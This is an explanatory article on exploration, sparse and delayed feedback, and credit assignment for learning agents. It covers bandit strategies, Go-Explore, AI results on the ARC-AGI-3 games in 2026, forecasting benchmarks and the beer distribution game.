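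*Optimism* directs the agent to what it hasn't tried. In a bandit problem, the agent adds a bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is large for options it has rarely tried and shrinks with each trial, so either the option turns out well or its total falls and the agent moves on. If the shopkeeper has sold coffee at £4 for a month and at £5 for one poor day, an optimistic shopkeeper tries £5 again. In the lock with the light, an optimistic agent assumes that any untried move may lead to success, so it goes straight to the first unsettled step and tries something new there, which is why it needs only 41 attempts. Optimism also makes untried dangerous actions look attractive, which is a serious problem where errors are irreversible.

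An agent that *seeks novelty* gives itself an extra reward for reaching situations it has rarely seen. After n visits to a situation, the extra reward might be proportional to 1/√n. The agent can then start learning long before it receives its first real reward. But new situations aren't always useful, so the agent may keep seeking them without getting closer to the real reward.

The most deliberate strategy is to choose the action expected to give the most information for the reward it gives up. In *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2014) have the agent estimate each action's expected shortfall against the best action and the information, in bits, it is expected to give about which action is best. The agent favours a low ratio of squared shortfall to information. Suppose a day of selling coffee at £5 would cost the shopkeeper £10 on average and yield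 0.1 bits, a ratio of 1,000. Closing for an hour to ask customers what they would pay would cost £20 and yield 1 bit, a ratio of 400, so she should close and ask. An optimistic agent would never do this, because closing the shop cannot be the most profitable action.

This rule also gives no weight to information that couldn't change the agent's choice, so it avoids the main fault of novelty seeking. But it needs more computation and sensible starting probabilities. With this rule, capability and prior knowledge can clearly reduce the number of trials.

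### Montezuma's Revenge

For years, researchers' standard test of exploration was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To get the first reward, a key, the player must climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, get past an enemy and climb another ladder. Random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that later rewards can be hundreds of precise actions apart. DQN, which explored by sometimes acting at random, scored zero after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

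*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) attributes poor exploration to two faults in earlier programs. Some lost track of promising places after leaving them. Others took random actions throughout the journey, so they rarely got back to a distant place. An agent that acts at random one step in ten has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of making 100 planned moves in a row.

The program Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached and the best route to each. It treats similar-looking screens as one place. It picks a place from the archive, returns there without exploring on the way, and then takes random actions. It adds any new places to the archive and repeats the process. A second phase uses the best routes as demonstrations to train a policy that copes with random variation in the game.

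Go-Explore scored 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier program and 4,753 for an average person. When the researchers told it which features mattered, such as the room number and the keys held, it scored 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. On Private Eye, Go-Explore scored 95,756 and EfficientZero scored 97, but Go-Explore had far more play than EfficientZero's two hours. Go-Explore also learned to put an object on a chosen shelf with a simulated robot arm, a task in which a standard program had found no reward in a billion frames.

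Go-Explore still explored by acting at random. It succeeded because it kept a record of the states it had reached and could return to them. In most of these experiments it returned by restoring a saved state of the simulator, but the shopkeeper can't go back to an earlier day. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns by using a learned policy, but it works only where earlier states can still be reached.

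A related trick is to start an agent partway along a route that someone else found. Qu and colleagues did this for hard mathematics problems by giving their model the opening of a human solution. The model then reached some correct answers, which gave it rewards to learn from, and what it learned also helped it with the same problems when the opening was removed. It solved 10% more of the hard training problems this way.

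### Asking the most informative question

In March 2026, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a large saving from informative exploration in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on the choices of raters, who saw two responses and picked the better one. The usual procedure collects all the ratings before training, but their system learned as the ratings came in and chose which pairs to ask about. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses. A set of 100 small networks predicted which response the rater would prefer in each possible pair, and the system sent the rater the pair on which their predictions varied most.

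For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, a rater's choice between "positive" and "Neutral" would be informative, while a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would not. With fewer than 20,000 ratings, the system matched what the usual procedure achieved with 200,000.

Part of this tenfold gain came from learning continuously, which beat the usual procedure even when the system picked pairs at random. The ratings also came from a larger AI model trained on human judgements, so the gain with human raters could differ. Asghari and colleagues project a gain of 1,000 times at a million ratings, but this extends their curves far beyond the data. Exploration was also low-risk in this setting, because a bad response wasted only the rater's time. Still, an agent that can get answers to only a few of its questions can learn much faster by choosing which ones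 to ask, provided it can identify where it is uncertain.

### When one final verdict is enough

Sometimes the only feedback an agent gets is the final result. Mathematical work since 2025 has clarified when this only makes learning harder and when it makes learning infeasible.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show how an agent can learn from records of past attempts that give only the total reward for each attempt. Their method finds a reward for each step such that the sums match the recorded totals, then learns as if those rewards had been in the records. Similarly, a shopper can often work out the price of each item from the totals of many bills, if the baskets differ enough. They prove that if the records contain every relevant action in every relevant situation often enough, the lack of step rewards increases the data needed by only a polynomial factor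 in the number of steps.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data an agent needs when it sees only total rewards. With H steps and a permitted error of ε, it needs on the order of H⁴/ε² recorded attempts, while the known lower limit for an agent that sees every step's reward is H³/ε². For a 20-step task, the difference is a factor of about 20. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that explore for themselves, as long as a single mixed set of experience could cover the situations that any policy would reach.

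These results assume that the verdict is a sum to which each good step adds something. In a lock, one wrong move makes the result zero, however many other moves were right. For such tasks, Ren and Xie prove that learning from records can require on the order of 2^H attempts, where H is the number of steps, even with only two moves per step. At 30 steps, their bound comes to about 270 million attempts. Good records of the individual moves don't help, because each correct move may appear in half of the attempts while all 30 appear together in only one in a billion.

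Even in a short task, sparse feedback can greatly increase the number of attempts an agent needs. Chen and colleagues construct two-step problems in which the reward depends on d features of the situation. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² when the agent receives a reward after each step, but exponentially in d when it receives only a final result.

All of these figures assume the worst case, in which the learner can't tell beforehand which moves are likely to be right. Prior knowledge changes them greatly because it helps at every step. If an agent can rule out three of the five moves at each step of the ten-step lock, only 1,024 sequences remain. If it picks the right move nine times in ten, it opens the lock on about one attempt in three, and learning only whether it succeeded then gives it 0.9 bits of information. But over 100 steps, the same skill succeeds about once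 in 38,000 attempts. A capable newcomer can therefore do well with a single pass-or-fail result on a short task but learn almost nothing from one on a long task, even if it is equally skilled at each step.

### Adding feedback during training

When nearly every attempt is judged a failure, developers can temporarily make the task easier. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) takes problems that a model has failed 64 times in a row and rewrites them in easier formats, such as multiple choice, so that some attempts succeed. The gains carry over to the original problems.

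In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) changed what the environment showed two small language models as they trained on simulated science experiments and multi-step tasks with software tools. In the first half of training, the environment sometimes suggested an action, such as going into the laboratory. In the second half, it sometimes added detail to what the agent saw, for example that part of a circuit still had no power. Hints about actions helped most at the start, while the extra detail was more useful once the agent had some skill.

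In tests without any of this help, the models scored an average of 2.8 percentage points higher than models trained in the ordinary environments. The gain ranged from 0.7 to 4.6 points, depending on the model and the training method. Some scores fell, including one model's score on requests that left out essential information, which dropped from 41% to 34%, perhaps because the model had learned to follow prompts from the environment instead of asking a question.

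Yuan and colleagues also tried AppWorld, a harder benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps by writing code. Reward stayed at zero for both models despite the extra feedback. Hints for single steps help little if the chance of completing the whole task stays close to zero. The hints also have to come from someone who already knows the setting, and a newcomer may have no such person to ask.

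## How well current AI agents explore unfamiliar environments

A newcomer with nobody to ask has to act to find out how a setting works, and sometimes even what counts as success. The best evidence on how well AI agents do this comes from *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The best AI score was 0.5% that month and 100% in November.

### Games without instructions

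The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, and nobody explains what any of these do. An AI model gets each screen as text, with a prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Human testers started with the same information.

The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". Players can still use very general knowledge, such as that objects persist, that things fall or bounce, and that some things pursue goals. This kind of knowledge helped people most in the platform game that Dubey and colleagues redrew.

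Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules the player has already encountered. Reward is sparse because only winning a level counts as success, and the designers required that a million random moves not be enough to win any level after the first. But the player sees the result of each move immediately.

### How the scoring works

Scores depend on how few actions a player takes, not on how long it thinks. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent wins in a actions, its score for that level is

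(h/a)²

With a baseline of 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Without the squaring they would score 50% and 10%, which the designers thought too generous to agents that succeed by trying everything. In official tests, ARC Prize limits the cost by stopping a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level, so an agent that completes the level scores at least 4%, and the one that needs 100 actions would score zero instead of 1%.

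Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so an agent that wins only the first level, at the human pace, scores 1/21, or about 5%. A score below 1% therefore means that a model usually failed to win even this introductory level, or won it very slowly.

To set the baseline, ARC Prize had about ten members of the public play each game once at a test centre in San Francisco. It first used the second-best player's number of actions on each level, then switched in April 2026 to the median among the players who won the level. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it switched because an early choice in at least one level could put the lowest count out of reach however well someone played afterwards, so one lucky player could set a baseline that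 skill alone couldn't match. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that an excellent player could make up for one weak level. The two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

A typical person would score well under 100%. ARC Prize calls the games fully solvable by humans because at least two people finished each one. Of the 342 attempts ARC Prize lists for its 25 public games, 145 (42%) reached the end. The median also leaves out everyone who never won the level. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

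### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize tested four leading models at launch. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, and Grok 4.20 scored lowest, at 0.10%. The table shows how scores rose after that. In the standard condition, a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. In the other, it also keeps its private reasoning and uses memory features built by its developer.

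| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard condition | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

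The dates from July onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the results that the foundation published on 4 December. The early scores may be slightly too low by the later standard, because the foundation reworded its prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward and, to save money, did not retest the six models it had already scored, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 5 might have scored higher than 30.2% at its maximum reasoning effort, which there was no time to test, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

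Many cheaper models still score close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. In early November, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6%, although it scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2, an older benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from worked examples. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on ARC-AGI-2, at 84%, but reached 72% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize does not list the memory condition for each score, so differences in memory may explain part of this gap. Still, the gap suggests that a model can be good at inferring rules from examples someone else has chosen but bad at finding examples for itself.

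### Right about a move, wrong about the game

In the spring, when leading models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and compared the models' stated reasoning with a correct strategy for each game. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the most common fault was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player must turn a container and then dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the container and another applied the paint, but it never worked out that it had to use them together, and it scored zero.

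The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bats a ball at a wall of bricks. It based its theory of the whole game on a slight visual resemblance and wasted moves testing it. Prior knowledge similarly misled the people who walked straight to the princess in another of Dubey and colleagues' games.

Winning a level could reinforce a mistake. In one game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The real rules involved pushing objects and matching shapes, but the first level could be won by acting on the false theory. On the second level, the model concluded that it had to click on each target to fill it, and it never recovered. The first win was accurate feedback, but it showed only that those 37 actions worked. People found this game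 hard too, and five of the ten human testers never got past the second level.

The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on a theory and pursue it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the right one, but kept returning to the others and seldom turned any of them into a plan.

### What the models could remember

Part of GPT-5.5's indecision may have come from the test software. When OpenAI investigated the low scores of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 40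 screens would reach that limit.

OpenAI then ran the model with two of its ordinary settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old messages instead of dropping them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted such general settings as fair if every customer can use them and nobody designed them for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now reports scores with and without these settings.

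The effect was larger still for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores at six levels of reasoning effort. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard condition. With the memory features on, all six were between 96.7% and 99.9%, even the one with reasoning effort set to "none". On games that Astra solved under both conditions, it used 49% fewer tokens with the memory features on. It probably used many of the extra tokens in the standard condition to rediscover what it had already worked out.

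The model, the games and the feedback were the same in both conditions, so the gap came from how much the model could keep of what it had learned. An agent that learns in context can store what it learns only in that context. If the shopkeeper had a complete list of the prices she had charged but forgot every night why she had changed them, she would perform badly even though she reasoned as well as ever, and more feedback would hardly help.

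Which score better describes an agent at work depends on how long the work lasts. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so the higher score is the better guide for tasks about as long as these games. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should also be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to write. That ability matters for a job that lasts months, because the full record would not fit in any current model's context and the agent would have to rely on notes or summaries. Current models do less well when tested this way, but Fable 5.2's 81.2% is still well above the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average tester, even though it played private games that are harder than the public ones behind that estimate.

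### How Astra worked out the rules

Astra's notes show how it avoided the faults of the spring models. In one game, the player adjusts several coloured mechanisms by clicking on controls. Astra recorded each mechanism's length and each control's screen position in its own shorthand, then wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Opus 4.7 had worked out what single keys did, but Astra wrote down the effects in a form it could use to calculate a sequence of moves. ARC Prize had seen similar but less precise notes from other models.

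In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it began with a program that found routes, added others for fighting and for moving patrols, and wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened. A check like this would help expose a false theory that had got Astra through a level by luck.

At maximum effort and with its memory intact, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even after it learned to win. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as nearly binary, because a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands a game.

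The comparison somewhat favors Astra. ARC Prize paid its human testers for each game they finished, so they had little reason to save moves, and they had no scratch pad and at most 30 minutes per game. Astra could reason at length before each move, and its run at maximum effort cost about $315 a game, compared with about $13 for a human tester's time. For a newcomer to a real setting, however, thinking longer to make fewer moves is worthwhile. If the shopkeeper could avoid half of her trial price changes this way, she would lose fewer regulars.

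Some earlier models could already do well if software made them work this way. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a system that has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against the record of play and use it to plan. In July 2026, Schema scored about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, although Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5% in ARC Prize's own test. The two results are not directly comparable because the public games are easier and, whenever Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, Fable 5 replayed it and the better score counted.

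*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.6% on a competition leaderboard for an open model running on a single graphics card. The model tests its guesses about a game with short bursts of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. So part of the progress in 2026 came from better procedure, in which the agent states a theory, tests it and keeps a record. Newer models seem to do much of this without special software.

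Practice on similar games may have helped too. *ARC-AGI-3* gives reasons to think that leading models had trained on many puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC benchmarks. Gemini 3, for example, used the benchmarks' colour numbering in its reasoning without having been told it. Developers could also have generated imitations of the new games. The private games share few rules with the public ones, so a model couldn't memorise solutions, but it could learn how to approach a grid game that comes without instructions. A perfect score would then partly reflect experience, and the same model might do worse in a different kind of setting. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also expects many problems in open-ended tasks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls GPT-6 Astra impressive but regards the robustness of its symbolic models as the key open question.

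### Exploring without a task

Two years earlier, language models explored badly even in simple bandit problems. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues described such problems in text to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The only arrangement that produced reliable exploration was GPT-4 reasoning step by step, with outside software summarising the results of each option so far. When GPT-4 got the same history as a plain list of rounds, it did not explore reliably. These models are long out of date, but here too success depended on how the agent received its past results.

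*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, May 2026) tested how well models explore without giving them a task. The models had up to 100 steps to find out as much as they could about each of three text-based worlds, which simulated a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. The researchers had listed what a good explorer should discover in each world, such as places, important objects and what one can do with them, and measured how much of the list each model covered.

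Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% on average, GPT-4.1 covered 49.3%, and several small open models covered between 12.6% and 30.9%. Exploring carried no penalty, yet GPT-4.1 stopped after about 36 steps on average, while Opus 4.5 took about 86. All of these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the effect of training matters more than the percentages themselves. An agent rewarded only for completing tasks has little reason to explore, and training two of the small models with such rewards lowered their coverage, in one case from 28.5% to 18.8%.

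Ye and colleagues then gave what each explorer had learned to a small model that carried out a task in the same world. Opus 4.5's findings raised the small model's success rate by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4.1's raised it by 2.0. Findings from small models lowered it by 0.7 to 2.2 points, so an incomplete account of an environment can be worse than none. To improve exploration, the researchers mixed one exploration run, rewarded for coverage, into every five task runs during training. One small model's success rate rose from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% when it could also explore before starting. In failed attempts, models trained this way repeated themselves less and recovered from 20% of their errors, while models trained only on tasks recovered from none.

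Another 2026 study, *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues), changed what a model varies when it explores during training. Random choices between actions often make no real difference, as when an agent taps the same phone button in two slightly different places. The researchers therefore had the model write a short strategy before acting, and put most of the randomness into the strategy. They sometimes showed it an earlier strategy that had failed, so that it could criticise that strategy and try something else. On a set of programming problems, the original model had solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best of the usual training methods reached a success rate of 64%, while the new method reached 73%, so it must have solved some problems that the original model had failed 2,048 times.

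### What the games leave out

ARC Prize points out that ARC-AGI-3 is deterministic and closed-ended. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player can learn it from a single try, whereas a shopkeeper may need weeks of sales to learn the effect of one price. Each game also has a fixed goal and a solution, and nothing changes while the player thinks.

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a wrong move only wastes actions. Some games have an undo button, and human testers could restart a level at any time. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions risk as one of the resources an intelligent agent should use sparingly, but its scoring measures every mistake, harmless or disastrous, by the number of actions it wastes. An agent can make many mistakes and still score 100%, because the human baseline includes all the moves people used to work out the rules. When ARC Prize found that a bad early choice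 in one level could not be corrected by later play, it changed the baseline so that the choice would matter less.

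## Delayed feedback

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, players see what each move does before they make the next one, but in most other settings an agent has to keep acting while it waits for results. People often use the word "delay" for three different difficulties. A result can be late even though the task was short and the cause is obvious, as when the shopkeeper posts a tax form and then only has to wait three months for the refund. A task can be long without any late results, as when a bricklayer spends a week on a wall but sees immediately whether each brick is level. And a prompt result can have many possible causes. If takings fall on the same day that the shopkeeper changes several things, waiting won't explain the fall.

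### What waiting costs

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds to regret in a stable setting and multiplies it in an adversarial one. In a stable setting, each option's results vary by chance around a fixed average, as in the basic bandit problem. In an adversarial setting, nothing has to stay fixed, and the results may come in whatever order hurts the learner most.

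For the stable world, let the gap of an option be how much less it earns on average than the best option. Then

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + the sum, over all options, of (gap × most results outstanding for that option)

For the adversarial world, let f(n) be the most regret the learner can have after n rounds without delay, and G the largest number of results outstanding at any one time. Then

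regret with delay ≤ (G + 1) × f(n/(G + 1))

In typical problems f grows with the square root of n, so delay makes this limit √(G + 1) times as high.

The difference arises because old results remain useful in a stable world. If customers' habits don't change, last month's result is as informative as today's, so the agent can store results and use them in any order. Joulani and colleagues run an ordinary learning method on the stored results. When the method selects an option with no stored result, the agent keeps choosing that option until one arrives. The only extra loss comes from choices the agent makes while waiting for results.

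In an adversarial world the order matters, so the agent can't do this. Joulani and colleagues instead run several copies of the learning method, and each copy waits for the result of its last choice before it makes another. With G results outstanding, the agent needs G + 1 copies. Each copy has to learn everything from its own small share of the experience. A cleverer method can't always avoid the resulting loss. Suppose conditions stay the same for exactly as long as results take to arrive, and then change. The agent makes every choice in each period before it learns anything about that period. This example proves that the multiplied loss is unavoidable for learners that eventually see what every option would have earned. Joulani and colleagues had no such proof for bandit problems.

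Suppose the shopkeeper hands out ten vouchers a day, choosing between two kinds that are both valid for 30 days. She learns what a voucher earned only when it expires, so she makes about 300 decisions before the first result. If the better kind earns £2 more on average and her customers stay the same, the delay costs her at most £600 (300 × £2), even if she hands out vouchers for ten years.

If her customers keep changing, the delay can multiply her regret by √301, or about 17. She could lose up to about £2,100 in the first year, compared with at most £120 without the delay. After four years both limits double, to about £4,200 and £240, so the delay is still costing her money. These are worst cases, and most real shops lie somewhere between the two worlds.

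Both formulas measure delay by the number of decisions still awaiting results, not by days. If she handed out one voucher a day, only 30 results would be outstanding, and in the stable case she would lose at most £60. An agent that makes a thousand decisions a day would have 30,000 outstanding after the same month. Acting faster, or in many copies at once, therefore increases the loss from delay unless results also come faster.

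The formula above applies the largest backlog to every round, even if it occurred only once. Later work improved the adversarial result to a limit that grows with √(T + D), where T is the number of rounds and D is the sum of all the delays. Suppose an agent makes 3,000 decisions, waits 300 rounds for each of the first 300 results, and gets the rest immediately. Ignoring constant factors, the older limit is about 950, the newer one is about 305, and the limit without delay is about 55.

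*Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that achieves the better rate without knowing the delays in advance. If both players use it in a game where one's gain is the other's loss, the result is better still, and each player's regret stays proportional to the largest backlog, however long they play. So a changing world can cause much less regret when it changes because someone else is learning in a predictable way. However, these players get more information than a bandit agent, because each late result also shows which way to adjust the action.

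### Working out which action mattered

None of this lets an agent identify which of its actions caused a result when several could have. The standard remedy for this credit assignment problem is to learn a *value estimate*, a prediction of the total reward still to come from a given situation. If a chess player's estimated chance of winning falls from 50% to 10% when she loses her queen, she can blame the move that lost it without waiting for checkmate. A program can do the same by comparing its estimates before and after each action and adding any reward it received in between.

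But the program must first learn these estimates from the same late results. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers typically have to train the estimator from scratch for each new environment. A program new to an environment therefore lacks good estimates when it most needs them.

Another remedy is to spread the final reward over the earlier steps. Jia and colleagues do this by finding step rewards that add up to the recorded totals. A simpler way is to use a discount factor, which gives most credit to the steps nearest the reward whether or not they helped. Huo and colleagues start from discounted credit and adjust it using the environment's replies. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a reply of "Nothing happens" reduces a step's weight, while a reply that the agent has picked something up increases it. A run of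 steps without progress also reduces the weight. The method uses only a list of phrases to judge the steps, so it doesn't need another model.

Two small models trained with the new method, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, completed 95.3% and 96.0% of the ALFWorld tasks. With a common method that gives every step in an attempt the same credit, they completed 77.9% and 83.3%. GraphGPO, the strongest competing method, also assigns credit step by step and reached 92.7% and 95.3%. It completed slightly more tasks than the new method on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Most of the improvement over the common method therefore comes from giving steps separate credit, rather than from the new method's particular way of doing so.

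The phrase list only works where the environment gives prompt feedback on whether an action was useful. The shopkeeper got no message that her price rise had driven away a regular customer. Her takings went up in the first week, so a similar rule would have given the price rise extra credit.

A language model can instead reason about what probably caused a result. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), one model plays a simple game, and another reads what happened after each step and writes advice for that step, such as to pick up the green key before heading for the grey box. The researchers put the advice into the player's prompt and measure how the probabilities of its actions change. If the advice raises the probability of picking up the key from 20% to 60%, that action gets positive credit, based on the logarithm of 60/20.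 Further training makes the player more likely to take the actions with the most credit.

The researchers first tested the credit itself in a one-dimensional world with a key at one end and a door at the other, where they could calculate the true value of every action. The estimates from about 10 recorded attempts were as accurate as those from about 1,000 attempts with the usual method of averaging results. They then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on four tasks in BabyAI, a small grid world. It needed about a tenth as many steps as a model of the same size that used learned value estimates, and about a fiftieth as many as a small network trained from scratch. It also outperformed GPT-4o mini, the model that wrote the advice, so it wasn't just copying that model.

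This saving comes largely from the adviser's prior knowledge, such as that keys open doors. A false belief could make the adviser credit the wrong steps. Training still worked when the researchers supplied advice that was right only 70% of the time, but they chose the errors at random, whereas a false belief would bias the advice. They also tested the method only on tiny worlds with few possible actions.

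### Predicting a result before it arrives

An agent that can predict a late result from early signs doesn't have to wait for it. In *The Surrogate Index*, the economists Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) use older records to fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from early measurements. In a new experiment, they take only the early measurements and compare the predicted outcomes of treated and untreated people. For a job training programme in California, a year and a half of data would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

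Suppose the shop's old records show that customers who came at least twice in a fortnight spent £300 over the next year, while the others spent £100. The shopkeeper raises her prices, and the share who come at least twice falls from 80% to 70%. After two weeks, she can estimate that the price rise will reduce spending per customer over the next year from £260 to £240.

The estimate is right only if the price affects yearly spending entirely through the early measurement. If some regulars keep coming twice a fortnight but resent the price and leave in the summer, the estimate leaves out the loss. The old relationship between the early measurement and yearly spending must also still hold, and it may not if a supermarket has opened nearby. The customers she compares must be alike apart from the price, or she may blame the price for a fall that happens every January. Finally, somebody must already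 have waited for the late outcomes and recorded them, so a newcomer to a shop without records can't build the index.

Language models can practise prediction on questions that have already been resolved. A developer takes a question such as whether inflation will pass 3% by June, shows the model only what was public in March, and asks for a probability. The model's answer can be scored at once, whereas people who made the forecast in March had to wait three months. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) extends training in forecasting to questions without a fixed list of answers.

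The *Brier score*, a common score for forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Resolved questions are useful for practice but unreliable as tests, because the answer may be in the model's pretraining data or in an article its search tool returns from after the event. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published analyses, several papers report that AI beats *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records, but these papers rely on resolved questions and many acknowledge such leaks. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark ForecastBench avoids leaks by asking about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. But this means waiting for outcomes again, and a new system has to wait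 50 days for a place on the main leaderboard.

AI forecasters have improved quickly on that benchmark. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically tied with the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system, which combines several models with a search for recent news, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets.

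The evidence for the human side of this comparison is weak, because the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024 and the institute extrapolates from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human record. On another benchmark, FutureEval, professional forecasters still outperform individual AI systems, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

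Some of the AI systems' success on market questions may also come from the current market price, which ForecastBench gives entrants and which is itself a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 entrants did worse than the price they received and that none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it. An entrant that copied the price would have ranked near the top. An agent trying to predict how its customers will respond if it raises its prices has no such forecast to start from.

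### The beer game

An agent can handle a delay badly even when it knows how long the delay is. The best-known evidence comes from the beer distribution game, which *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; journal version 1989) used to study how people manage stock. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they order beer from the next player up the chain, and it arrives several weeks later. They pay 50 cents a week for each case in stock and $1 for each case they owe. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, four cases a week at first and eight for the rest of the game.

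That single change sets off huge swings. The retailer runs low on stock and orders extra. Nothing arrives for weeks and the stock keeps falling, so the retailer orders extra again. The wholesaler sees these large orders and does the same, and so on up the chain. By the time the beer arrives, far too much is on the way. In one session that MIT News describes, a team's unfilled orders grew from 8 to 152.

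The average team's costs in Sterman's experiment were about ten times the benchmark, which he calculated from a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. The players' main mistake was largely ignoring beer they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes. By his estimates, 100 extra cases in stock led players to cut their next order by 26 cases, but 100 extra cases on the way led them to cut it by only 9. Most players also failed at credit assignment. They looked for the solution in the wrong place because they blamed the swings on their customers, whose demand had changed only once.

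In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models and compared their costs with those of teams drawn from more than 100 students. GPT-4o mini, an older model, incurred about twice the students' costs. Without special training, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, were 77% lower. The best arrangement, which added spending limits and shared information about demand, had costs 80% lower.

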